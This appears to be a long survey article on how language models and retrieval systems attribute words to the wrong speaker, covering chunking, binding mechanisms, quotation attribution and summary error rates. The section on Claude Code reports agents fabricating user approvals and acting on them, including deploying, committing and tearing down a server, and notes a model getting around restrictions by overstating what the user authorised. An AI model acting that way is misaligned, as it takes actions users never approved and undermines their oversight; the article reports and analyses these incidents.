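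The models could usually find the answer when they received just one of the documents, so much of the difficulty came from receiving documents about namesakes together. However, the automatic scoring checks whether the right names and answers occur, but not whether each answer is matched to the right name. If a model gave Felix's dates to Joseph and Joseph's to Felix, the answer would count as complete. Lee and colleagues knew of this possibility and found no such swap in 600 answers they read.

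*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested later models on 1,000 of these questions. An answer passed if it included every valid answer and no wrong one. With all the documents in a single prompt, Llama 3.3 passed 54.2 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 51.5 percent. The researchers then gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate, and had another copy combine their answers. Llama 3.3's pass rate rose to 58.2 percent and GPT-4o mini's to 63.0 percent. This criterion doesn't require the model to match each fact to the right person either, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from better attribution.

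Wang and colleagues also varied how many documents supported each of two correct answers. As the ratio went from 1:1 to 1:3, accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8 percent. They attribute the drop to the model leaving out the answer with fewer documents. A model may leave out someone who shares a name with a celebrity for the same reason.

A date, a relative or a place usually distinguishes namesakes, and a short chunk may contain none of these. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) gave five models records of different historical people with identical names. Every model got all five cases wrong when it had only the names. With evidence from the sources, one model, Sol, resolved four cases and declined to decide the fifth. Five cases are very few, but they support the obvious point that comparing names cannot separate two people with the same name.

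Software can also check for namesakes before it collects anything. *mimeo* (2026) does this in a tool that compiles an expert's public work for use by AI agents. The tool uses one web search and one call to a language model to determine whether several notable people share the name. If they do, the user picks one, or the program stops if no user is available. The precaution seems small, given that merged identities have led to lawsuits.

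### Repairs to the retrieved text

The most direct fix is to split a conversation where the speaker changes. Pellet and colleagues compared 14 ways of dividing the French debates, including one chunk per turn and a sliding window of three turns. The household assistant in *Your Home Remembers* (2026) adds turns to a passage until the next one would push the passage past a target length, and it never splits a turn.

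This only works if the speaker turns are correct. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) warns that diarization errors merge chunks or split them in the wrong places. The household assistant runs diarization separately on each stretch of audio, so a language model has to reconcile the speaker labels afterwards.

Cutting at every turn also isolates short replies. A chunk containing only "They retracted that story" keeps its author but loses the accusation it answers. A window of three turns would usually keep the two together, but would put several speakers in each chunk. Pellet and colleagues got better retrieval when they chose how to split the text based on the type of question than when they split it the same way for every question.

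The most careful test of such repairs used Wikipedia articles and research papers, not conversations. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund, 2026) compared fixed-length chunks with chunks that ended at section boundaries, keeping the average sizes almost equal. Some conditions also put the title and section headings before each chunk. Because any added text changes a chunk's embedding, the study included a placebo that used headings from a different document.

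The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a search ranks new evidence near the top. Real headings scored 0.010 higher than the placebo on Wikipedia and 0.016 higher on the papers, so the content of the headings mattered. Cutting at section boundaries helped two to four times as much as adding the headings, but all these effects were small.

A conversation divides naturally into turns, and the speaker's name is the nearest thing it has to a heading. The study by Kuehlkamp and colleagues therefore gives some reason to expect that splitting by turn and repeating the speaker's name in each chunk would help a search a little. The main benefit for attribution would come after the search, when the model reads the chunks, and the study's score doesn't measure that. If every chunk of Ben's speech begins with his name, the model can see who is speaking whichever chunk it receives, though a wrong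 name would also be repeated in every chunk. The baseline in *Don't Just Listen, Try Planning* writes the time and the speaker label into every utterance.

Another repair adds a description of where the chunk comes from. In Anthropic's version, called contextual retrieval, a language model writes a short note on each chunk's place in the document, and the software puts the note before the chunk. *CRAwLeR* (2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, which counted how often the needed text was missing from the top 20 results. The notes alone reduced these failures by 35 percent. Adding keyword search raised the reduction to 49 percent, and also reordering the results raised it to 67 percent.

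Independent results are less impressive. In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' comparison, fixed-length chunks with such notes ranked below plain chunks cut at section boundaries. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that adding context to the embeddings generally helps a search across a whole collection. Kuehlkamp and colleagues cite evidence that it hurts a search within one document, as a question about a single meeting would require. A note such as "Ben on Lee's contracts" could still help with attribution even if it didn't improve the search, provided the model that wrote it identified Ben correctly.

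Late chunking, which *Reconstructing Context* (2025) compares with the usual order of steps, processes the whole document first and then divides the resulting numbers into chunks. The embedding of Ben's second chunk could therefore reflect his name and Lee's, which may make the chunk easier to find. But the chunk's text doesn't change, so the model that reads it still receives "I checked two years of his invoices" without either name.

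Software can also store the author as a separate field, so that a search for Ben's views covers only Ben's posts. That alone would not prevent a quoter error, because Ben's post also contains Ana's sentence. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) goes further with a system that collects the views of members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The system keeps only the chosen member's turns and instructs a language model to extract the views the member expresses and ignore those the member attributes to others. It stores each view with a verbatim quotation and the member's role on that date. Assistants that remember group chats face the same task with many more speakers.

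If the extraction works as intended, Ben's record would not contain Ana's accusation. It might not contain his correction either, because the system discards turns shorter than 80 characters as procedural, and "They retracted that story" has 25.

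## How a language model ties words to speakers

Even if transcription, scraping and retrieval leave the correct name on every message in the residents' thread, the model still has to connect "They retracted that story" with Ben. Models can fail at this step. The small Llama model that Kwon and colleagues tested scored close to chance on same-speaker questions even when every label was right.

Researchers who study the inside of language models call this connection binding. Most of their experiments use short artificial texts about who lives where or who likes what, so any conclusion about real threads is an inference. With texts this simple, researchers can alter the connection inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

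### Swapping two people's facts

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates at each layer using the surrounding text. Feng and Steinhardt examined these activations in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They typically gave the model a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked it which city Bob lives in.

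They found that the model marks each pair with a binding ID, a vector that it adds to the activations of both members of the pair. For the two countries this looks roughly like:

activation of "France" = *f*(France) + *b*(0)

activation of "Thailand" = *f*(Thailand) + *b*(1)

Here *f* represents the word itself, and *b* represents the pair it belongs to. Alice's activation has a matching marker for pair 0, and Bob's has one for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches his.

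Feng and Steinhardt tested this by exchanging the markers. They estimated the difference *b*(1) − *b*(0) from many texts, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, without changing the text. Accuracy fell from 99 to 0 percent on questions about the first person and from 100 to 3 percent on questions about the second. The model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, an error similar to swapping two speakers. When they exchanged the names' markers as well, accuracy returned to 97 and 99 percent. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

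Every sufficiently large model examined in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, although one question-answering task involved a different method. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses a similar intervention, changing the ID at the name in the question and counting how often the model then gives the other entity's attribute.

### Why the middle of a list is harder

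In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 groups, rather than just two pairs, and found that models combine three signals to retrieve the right item. To separate the signals, they ran a model on two texts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the altered text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

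They then copied the activation of the last token from the altered run into the original run, just before the model retrieved its answer. Each signal predicts a different result:

| Signal | What the copied activation contains | Predicted answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second clause" | Jam |
| Lexical | "The clause with Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |

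With 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers in the middle. That percentage measures how often the positional signal controls the answer after an intervention, not how accurate the model is. An undisturbed model can still find the right item using the other two signals.

The positional signal weakens because it becomes blurred. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score that the model gives to the item in group *i* as a sum:

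score(*i*) = *w*₁ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*₂ · 1(*i* = *l*) + *w*₃ · 1(*i* = *r*)

*N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, the group that the positional signal indicates. The other two terms add points only to *l* and *r*, the groups that the lexical and reflexive signals indicate. The *w*s are weights learned from the model's behaviour. The bell curve is wide in the middle of the list, so neighbouring groups also receive points there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's similarity to a small Gemma model's output probabilities was 0.95. A version with only an exact positional signal scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for assuming that all groups were equally likely.

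If the same thing happens in threads, a model that fails to track who wrote a message in the middle of the thread should tend to name someone who wrote a nearby message rather than a random participant. The model would then attribute Ben's correction to Ana or Carla more often than to someone who wrote forty messages earlier. The experiments make this plausible but did not test it.

The form of the question may matter too. A model processes text from left to right, so its activation for "Tim" can't include information about "tea", which comes later. The model therefore relies more on the reflexive pointer when the answer is the earlier item, as in "Who loves tea?", and more on the lexical signal when the answer is the last item. A transcript usually puts the speaker's name before the words, so a model would rely on different signals to answer "Who said the story had been retracted?" and "What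 did Ben say?", and could get one right and the other wrong.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted irrelevant sentences between the groups. As the text grew to 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal weakened in the Gemma model, and the positional signal became almost useless in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. The three signals appeared in all nine models they tested, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters. However, these were Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

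### One person, several relations

If Ana relays an accusation against Lee and Ben disputes it, a model has to keep track of how each person relates to the accusation as well as who each person is. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each person has several attributes. For instance, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin.

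Dai and colleagues found that the activations in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters form a grid, with the person's number along one axis and the relation's number along the other. "Berlin" is in the cell for the second person and the second relation. When they shifted an activation along the relation axis, the original answer became less likely and the answer from the next cell became more likely. Disturbing the grid lowered accuracy, while equally strong disturbances in random directions had little effect.

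By analogy, an error along the person axis would produce a speaker swap. An error along the relation axis could produce speaker-subject confusion, making Lee the accuser instead of the accused. Nobody has shown that real errors in thread summaries arise this way.

A model can also contain information that isn't available for answering a particular question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters with traits. While the model processed the words about Bob, its activations contained both his trait and the trait of Alice, the character before him, in separate "slots". The slot for the previous character helped the model work out who came after Alice and whether two neighbours had opposite traits. But the answer to a question such as who the tall character was depended only on the activations at Alice's own words. Changing the copy of her trait at Bob's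 words did not affect the answer.

This limitation led Bogdan and Lindsey to test sentences that attach one object to two people, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that reverses the roles for drinks. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance on questions about who did what, and several much larger models made regular mistakes. Even a score of 75 percent would be unimpressive, because a model could reach it by keeping one of the two connections and guessing the other. Most models were almost perfect when each person had a separate sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the combined sentences well, so this weakness had largely disappeared from the best models by early 2026.

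Reports on discussions often have the same grammar, as in "Ana repeated and Ben disputed the accusation." For a weaker model, "Ana repeated the accusation. Ben disputed it." is probably safer.

### Does adding speakers make inference worse?

The binding experiments suggest that models should make more errors when a conversation has more participants. Snepvangers (2026) looked for this effect in transcripts of natural conversation in a bachelor's thesis, *LLM performance on multi-interlocutor NLI tasks*. The models had to decide whether a statement followed from the conversation, contradicted it or did neither. Snepvangers compared conversations with two to seven speakers and kept their length almost constant, at roughly 313 characters on average.

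Accuracy didn't decline systematically as the number of speakers grew. But the five main models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, levelled off at about 60 percent, and an earlier classifier had scored 58.9 percent on the same dataset by using clues in the wording of the statements, without seeing the conversations. If the models relied on the same clues, the number of speakers could hardly affect their scores.

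Another of Snepvangers's experiments supports this explanation. The statements took the perspective of the last speaker in each conversation, so accuracy should have jumped when that person first appeared, but it didn't. The passages were also very short, so seven speakers could say little in 313 characters. The thesis is therefore better evidence that the test was flawed than that models handle conversations with many speakers well.

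### Text without labels

When a text has no speaker labels, the model has to infer who is speaking, and the difficulty depends heavily on the clues the writer left. Novels are useful for measuring this because readers have annotated the speakers of tens of thousands of quotations. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) divides more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels into three kinds. The table gives the percentage that each system attributed correctly.

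| How the narrator introduces the speaker | Michel and colleagues' best model | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| By name ("Sarrasine cried") | 99.3 | 94.9 |
| By a pronoun or description ("she said") | 95.5 | 93.1 |
| Not at all | 89.3 | 81.8 |
| All quotations | 94.5 | 89.8 |

The best model for attributing quotations is a small specialised one, not a chatbot. Earlier systems of this type usually attributed one quotation at a time. This model processes a long passage once and scores all the quotations in it against all the names, pronouns and descriptions that might refer to their speakers. Training on several quotations together seems to help the model connect distant mentions of the same character. Enlarging the passage from 500 to 2,000 tokens raised accuracy on quotations with no introduction from 86.9 to 89.3 percent.

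These scores come from fairly favourable conditions, because both systems had a correct list of characters and the results cover only characters mentioned at least ten times. Even so, about 2 percent of the quotations had no usable mention of the true speaker within 2,000 tokens. *GraphLit* (2026), which also attributes quotations in novels, reports the same problem and calls such quotations unanswerable. A system that has to choose a name for one of them can only choose a wrong one. The same is true of a chatbot that receives a chunk without the speaker's name, unless it says that it doesn't know.

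General-purpose models became competitive at this task early. *Who Said What* (Zhong, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on the available English and Chinese datasets and found that ChatGPT, given four worked examples in its prompt, matched or beat specially trained systems on some of them. News writers usually name their sources, so the difficulty in news comes more from layered reports, where Murzaku and Rambow's models often named the wrong source.

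Speakers are introduced less often in conversation than in a novel. *Speaker Fuzzy Fingerprints* (2025) tried to identify who spoke lines from the television series *Friends* based on their text. Accuracy was 27 percent for isolated lines and over 70 percent with the five preceding turns. The earlier turns helped because many lines are answers or short reactions that mean little by themselves. Adding a sixth preceding turn made the results slightly worse.

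Recent large models still do poorly on conversations without speaker labels. *Voices as Handles* (2026) removed the labels from 120 dialogues, including meetings, earnings calls and television scenes, but kept the breaks between turns. It then asked GPT-5.6-terra how many people took part in each dialogue. The model gave the exact number for about 34 percent of the dialogues and was within one for 72 percent. A model that counts four speakers as three has probably merged two of them, although the task did not test attribution directly.

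### Who is "you"?

If Ana says "You promised to call the client" in a meeting with Ben and Carla, she is accusing one of them of breaking a promise. To report this correctly, a model needs to identify both the speaker and the person she was addressing. Researchers call the second task addressee recognition.

In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could tell who was being addressed in Japanese discussions among three people. Only about 20 percent of turns were explicitly addressed to someone, and GPT-4o's accuracy was barely above chance. It correctly identified the addressee of a question clearly directed at one participant, but in two other examples it wrongly answered that nobody in particular was being addressed. Inoue and colleagues note that in one of these the speaker was looking at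 the addressee, a clue that was available to the people in the room but missing from the transcript.

Newer results are better but uneven. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) compared models with people on recorded meetings. Language models predicted the next speaker better than people did, even without sound or video. This task depends partly on knowing how conversations usually go, which may be why text was enough. A model that received sound and video detected addressees better than the text-only models but worse than people. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that models have more trouble recognising addressees than choosing a suitable reply, especially when the address is implicit.

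### The pull of expectation

When the text leaves the speaker uncertain, it is reasonable to ask who would be likely to say such a thing. Suppose an unlabelled thread contains the line "We should complain to the paper." The order of the turns makes Carla three times as likely as Ben to have written it. But Ben has criticised the paper all week, and his earlier messages make him six times as likely as Carla to write those words. If the two clues are independent, they combine by multiplication:

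odds of Ben against Carla = 1/3 × 6 = 2

Ben is now the more likely author, at odds of two to one. If Carla wrote the line, a sensible inference has produced a speaker swap, which readers are unlikely to question because the line sounds like Ben.

A label reading "Carla" should outweigh any expectation about who would say the words. But a model may bind the label to the words only weakly, as can happen with items in the middle of a list, and then answer from expectation instead. The speech models in *HEAR Who Said What* made a similar mistake when they relied on the content of a remark instead of the voice. With text, researchers can test for this by swapping the names in a transcript and checking whether the answers change accordingly.

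A model's expectations about who said something also depend on which people appear in its training data. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to name the author of isolated quotations. With their reasoning modes switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right on only about 25 to 27 percent of a set of 7,964 quotations. Accuracy rose with the author's fame. Even after the researchers matched authors by the number of Google results for their names, the models were more accurate for White authors, especially White men.

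This tests memory rather than reading, since the models had no source to consult. In another condition, the researchers gave the models the quotation and its author's name and asked for a brief summary of the context in which it was written. The models often left out the author, which is close to dropped attribution. The instructions limited answers to one sentence, so lack of space may explain some of the omissions, but it wouldn't explain why they were more common for some groups of authors than for others.

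### User, assistant and tool text

Chatbot software joins the whole conversation into one text and marks each part with a role tag. The tag typically identifies the part as a system instruction from the developer, a message from the user, a reply from the assistant or the output of a tool such as a web search. The tags matter because the model is supposed to follow the user's instructions but treat a web page as information.

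The software can get these labels wrong before the model reads the text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's format has roles only for the user and the model, so a system message reaches Gemma as if the user had written it. The format also drops tool messages.

Even correct tags don't guarantee that a model will attribute text to the right speaker. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on how a text sounds than on how it is tagged.

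In Bogdan and Lindsey's experiments, a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. One of Qwen3-32B's slots represented earlier information from whichever role was currently speaking, and the model had no permanent slot for the user's statements or the assistant's. If other models work the same way, a model that mistook whose turn it was might also confuse the user's earlier statements with the assistant's, though this is speculation.

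Training can also cause role confusion. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be less inclined to side with users who described their personal conflicts. The trained model sometimes replied as if it were a character in the user's story. Further training that favoured replies in an assistant's voice substantially reduced the problem.

### Claude Code's imaginary approvals

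In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reported that it had mistaken its own text for their instructions. Such mistakes can have immediate consequences because the agent can run commands.

Dwyer's *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026) quotes what Claude wrote in the typo case. Claude listed the errors in his draft and then wrote, as if it were Dwyer, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." When he objected, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" On another occasion, Claude asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered as Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!" and added that it would check one of the routes manually.

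Dwyer later collected similar reports. One user's agent wrote an instruction to "tear down" a server with an expensive H100 processor and attributed the instruction to the user. Another agent asked itself whether to commit its progress (save the changes to the project's history) and treated the question as approval.

Dwyer first suggested that the surrounding software was mislabelling messages. That would explain Claude's confidence, since a model that receives a message tagged as the user's has good reason to say that the user sent it. He also noticed that the problem appeared for a day and then seemed to vanish for months, which would fit a bug that came and went with software updates.

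Other reports point to the model. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, two users describe Claude Code monitoring training runs unsupervised. Between checks it wrote messages that began with "Human:". Some told it to change how it monitored the runs, and it did. The users saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A language model can continue any kind of text, including the user's side of a conversation. Normally it ends its turn with a special marker, and the software stops it there. If it writes "Human:" as ordinary text instead, the software may let it continue, and the next lines will look like an instruction from the user.

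The reports from other products weaken the case for a single bug in Claude Code. Dwyer's later observation that the mix-ups seemed to happen more often as a conversation approached the limit of the context window also weakens it. Neither observation rules out software faults, because other products could have similar faults and long conversations give software more opportunities to mishandle messages.

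The clearest evidence comes from a different product, the code editor Cursor. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it*, a reply to a user's report confirmed that Cursor's software sometimes sent the model an instruction to continue an interrupted answer when the answer was already complete. The reply also confirmed a separate fault, in which the model copied tags such as "Human:" from its prompt into its own output. So the software is at fault in some cases and the model in others. Identifying the cause of a particular case requires the exact text sent to the model, which shows whether the false instruction was under the user's tag or the assistant's. The screenshots that most users posted don't show this.

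Anthropic appears to have addressed the problem most directly in the release notes for version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. Notifications about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, so that the agent doesn't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The change fits a case in the LessWrong discussion, in which a notice that a background agent had finished was immediately followed by "Yes, please commit", which the user had not typed. This suggests a combined cause, in which the software delivers a notice where the model might predict a reply from the user, and the model then generates that reply. But the release notes do not explain the earlier cases, and Dwyer does not mention such a notice when describing the typos.

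Anthropic also published a postmortem in April 2026 on a different fault in how Claude Code managed its context. That fault had passed code reviews and automated tests, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause, so a labelling bug that affects only occasional sessions could plausibly go unnoticed too.

The model's own contribution to misattribution may be shrinking. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs", a category that could include imaginary user messages. Its internal monitoring still found cases in which the model got around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Software can require the user to approve risky actions by pressing a button, so that approval doesn't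 depend on the model's memory of who said what and the model can't give it by writing "yes".

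## How often summaries and answers about conversations name the wrong speaker

Published error rates for speaker misattribution range from about 0.6 percent of answers to more than 20 percent of summaries, but the figures are for different errors in different kinds of conversation. None of them covers the leading models of late 2026.

### Why summarising invites the error

People in a conversation say "I" and "you", and a summary has to replace both with names. To paraphrase Ben's message "I agree with that, but you should ask her first" instead of copying it, a model has to identify the speaker and the addressee, then use one or more earlier messages to work out what "that" and "her" refer to. It can therefore read every speaker label correctly and still name the wrong person.

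*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a family chat. Freddie asks, "Nanna, are you coming to visit us soon?" Winnie, who is Nanna, replies that Nanna has broken her leg, referring to herself in the third person as grandparents do with small children. In one model's summary, "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, as if Winnie and Nanna were different people.

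Conversations also spread information across speakers and turns. Ana may propose a budget, Ben may object ten minutes later, and Carla may settle the matter with "fine, the lower one". To summarize this in a sentence or two, the model has to combine the pieces and attribute each one to the right person. News articles are easier because they are already in the third person and usually name the people they quote. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) reports that about 23 percent of GPT-4's summaries of conversations contained something the conversation didn't support, and cites a figure of under 5 percent for GPT-3's news summaries. Different people checked the two sets, so the gap is only approximate.

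### How researchers came to count it

Early summarisers were small models trained for the task, many based on a model called BART. In 2021, *Capturing Speaker Incorrectness* treated speaker errors in their output as a separate problem. In one example, Molly offers friends a free concert ticket. Hannah declines because she doesn't like the band, but Anna eagerly accepts. The draft summary said that neither Hannah nor Anna liked the band, a group overgeneralisation.

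A year later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to check summaries of 150 short chats from SAMSum, a collection that linguists wrote to resemble everyday messaging. Depending on the model, 36 to 50 percent of the summaries had at least one factual error, compared with 17 percent of the summaries written by people. The "subject-object error", in which someone or something involved in an event is wrong, missing or added, was among the most frequent mistakes. This category includes speaker swaps as well as other errors, such as naming the wrong recipient of a present.

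Ferracane and colleagues compared the errors in BART's summaries with those of two larger models, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca. References to the wrong person or thing made up a similar share of all errors in both groups, but the types of reference error differed. In BART's summaries, 95 percent were pronouns or nouns that pointed to the wrong thing, and 5 percent were misattributions, which credit information or a statement to the wrong source. In the larger models' summaries, 58 percent were misattributions. In one case, Person 2 says "Please call me or send e-mail", and the summary has Person 1 inviting Person 2 to call or email.

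This is likely because the larger models wrote longer and more abstract summaries, with more statements about who said or wanted what. The percentages are shares of errors, and GPT-4 made fewer errors than BART, so they don't show that misattribution became more common overall.

*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used longer conversations, from 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings. Five models wrote 1,479 summaries, each on a particular topic. Its error categories include "mis-referencing", in which a summary attaches a property or event from the conversation to the wrong entity, which need not be a person. In the published example, a summary says that the current fleet is over budget when the problem is with its replacement.

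Another of their categories, "stating opinion as fact", is the same as dropped attribution. One summary said that airlines had "forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was the opinion of a man named Trippler.

The most accurate of the five models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, made factual errors in 8.8 percent of sentences about the main topics of interviews and 4.4 percent of those about the main topics of council meetings. When the requested topic was marginal to the conversation, the rates were 13.6 percent for interviews and 9.4 percent for council meetings. These rates include other errors besides misattribution, so they are upper limits on how often it occurred.

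### DIAL-SUMMER's 192 conversations

The DIAL-SUMMER taxonomy by Ramnath and colleagues separates mistakes about speakers and turns from mistakes about what someone said within a turn. The table lists nine of its ten categories and where the errors tended to occur.

| Error | What the summary does | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | Middle of the summary |
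| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | Turns from the middle of the conversation |
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps or misnames the speakers | Middle of the summary |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or similar | Did not occur |
| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what someone said as fact | Start of the summary |
| Wrong linking | Joins details that don't belong together | Middle of the summary |
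| Changed meaning | Alters a word or phrase and with it the meaning | Middle of the summary |
| Extrinsic conversation | Adds something that nobody said | End of the summary |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an explanation or a motive | End of the summary |

The tenth category, omitting any detail at all, applied to 73.4 percent of the summaries, mainly because it is so strict.

Ramnath and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two annotators then checked each summary for each type of error. They found viewpoint distortion, or dropped attribution, in 40 summaries (20.8 percent). The results imply that at most 24 percent of the summaries contained speaker misattribution. That is the share with at least one false statement about speakers or turns, including summaries that only got the order wrong.

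Speaker misattribution occurred mostly in the middle of summaries, but errors scattered at random would also fall mostly there. The summaries averaged 4.3 sentences, and Ramnath and colleagues counted the three inner sentences of a five-sentence summary as the middle.

Dropped attribution is concentrated at the start of such summaries, which is more informative because the start is a single sentence. Users often open by explaining why they want something, and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. This can also happen later on. In one example, a user turns down some television series, saying they lack time, and the summary states that the user "did not have enough time to watch these shows", although the conversation establishes only that the user said so.

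A summary can also misrepresent a speaker by putting events in the wrong order, even when every name is right. In one conversation, a user asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, and the assistant's suggestions included the sitcom *Last Man Standing*. The user then explained that they had meant talk shows. The summary moved this explanation into the opening request, so the assistant appeared to have ignored an instruction it had not yet received.

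These conversations have only two parties, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", who take strict turns. A model can confuse each speaker with only one other, and it can often tell them apart by content, since one asks for things such as recipes and the other provides them. There is also no group to which it could wrongly attribute one member's view. The rates therefore can't be applied to a meeting of eight people, where misattribution is probably more frequent.

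### Searching for questions that fail

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested answers instead of summaries. Its benchmark, MeetingProbe, uses 20 transcripts of product design meetings, academic research meetings and parliamentary sessions. The three assistants tested, GPT-5.2-chat, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, received the transcript with every question.

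The Microsoft researchers used software to look for questions that the assistants would get wrong. A planning model chooses what kinds of question to ask next, such as who said something or what order events happened in. It receives the results so far but never the transcript. Another model receives the transcript and writes questions of those kinds that a participant might naturally ask. After the assistant answers, an LLM judge scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The process runs for 20 rounds of up to ten questions per transcript.

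To help the planning model choose, the software gives each kind of question *d* a priority:

priority(*d*) = *m*(*d*) + √(ln *N* / *k*(*d*))

Here *m*(*d*) is the share of earlier questions of that kind that produced a failure, counting each near miss as half a failure. *N* is the number of questions asked so far, and *k*(*d*) is the number of that kind. After 100 questions, a kind that failed in 6 of 20 attempts has a priority of 0.78, and one that failed in 1 of 20 has 0.53. A kind with only two attempts and no failures has 1.52, so the software also gives high priority to kinds it has rarely tried.

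A model sorted the failures into eight categories. Multiplying each assistant's failure rate by the share of its failures in a category gives the percentage of all questions that ended in that error:

| | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that failed (%) | 5.2 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| Share of failures with speaker misattribution (%) | 10.7 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| **Speaker misattribution, all answers (%)** | **0.6** | **1.4** | **3.0** |
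| Share of failures with invented tasks (%) | 15.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| **Invented tasks, all answers (%)** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **1.5** |

GPT-5.2-chat named the wrong speaker less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but it was no better at avoiding invented tasks, in which an assistant turns a general discussion into a particular person's commitment or adds a deadline that nobody set. Someone who reads in meeting notes that Ben will call the client may not care whether Ana made that promise or the model invented it. The improvement in speaker attribution therefore overstates how much more reliable meeting notes have become as a record of who promised what.

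Overconfident paraphrase was the largest category for all three assistants and made up 27.3 percent of the failures. In these answers, the assistant turned a vague remark containing a word like "this" into a definite claim. Interpreting "this", like interpreting "you", requires working out what the word refers to.

### Why 0.6 percent is not an everyday rate

Khairy and colleagues were looking for failures, so their questions are harder than a typical user's. On five of the transcripts, 7.1 percent of answers failed in the full search, compared with 2.9 percent when the software picked the kinds of question at random. If random selection reduced speaker errors in the same proportion, GPT-5.2-chat's rate would be about 0.2 percent. This estimate is rough because the search may have increased some errors more than others. Even the random questions came from a model rather than from people who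 had missed a meeting.

The categories also overlap, but the classification puts each failure into only one, so an answer with both a wrong speaker and an invented figure counts once. A wrong answer about who first raised something counts as a timing error, although many such answers presumably name the wrong person. If all the timing errors named the wrong person, GPT-5.2-chat's misattribution rate would rise from 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Another category, for tentative discussions reported as firm decisions, overlaps with group overgeneralisation.

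The judge may have made mistakes too, although it caught 93 of the 95 speaker swaps that the researchers planted in correct answers. The estimate for GPT-5.2-chat is based on only about 19 cases of speaker misattribution, so given sampling error alone, the true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from roughly 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

Errors could also be more common in everyday use than in the test, because wrong speaker labels in an automatic transcript would add to the model's own mistakes. However, the model can sometimes correct or compensate for wrong labels when it summarises, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two transcription competitions.

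### Formal and informal meetings

All three assistants failed most often on product design meetings and least often on parliamentary sessions. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed for any reason, because Khairy and colleagues don't report speaker errors separately for each type of meeting.

| Meetings | Speakers in each | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
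| Product design | 4 | 7.0 | 14.5 | 20.2 |
| Academic research | 4–8 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
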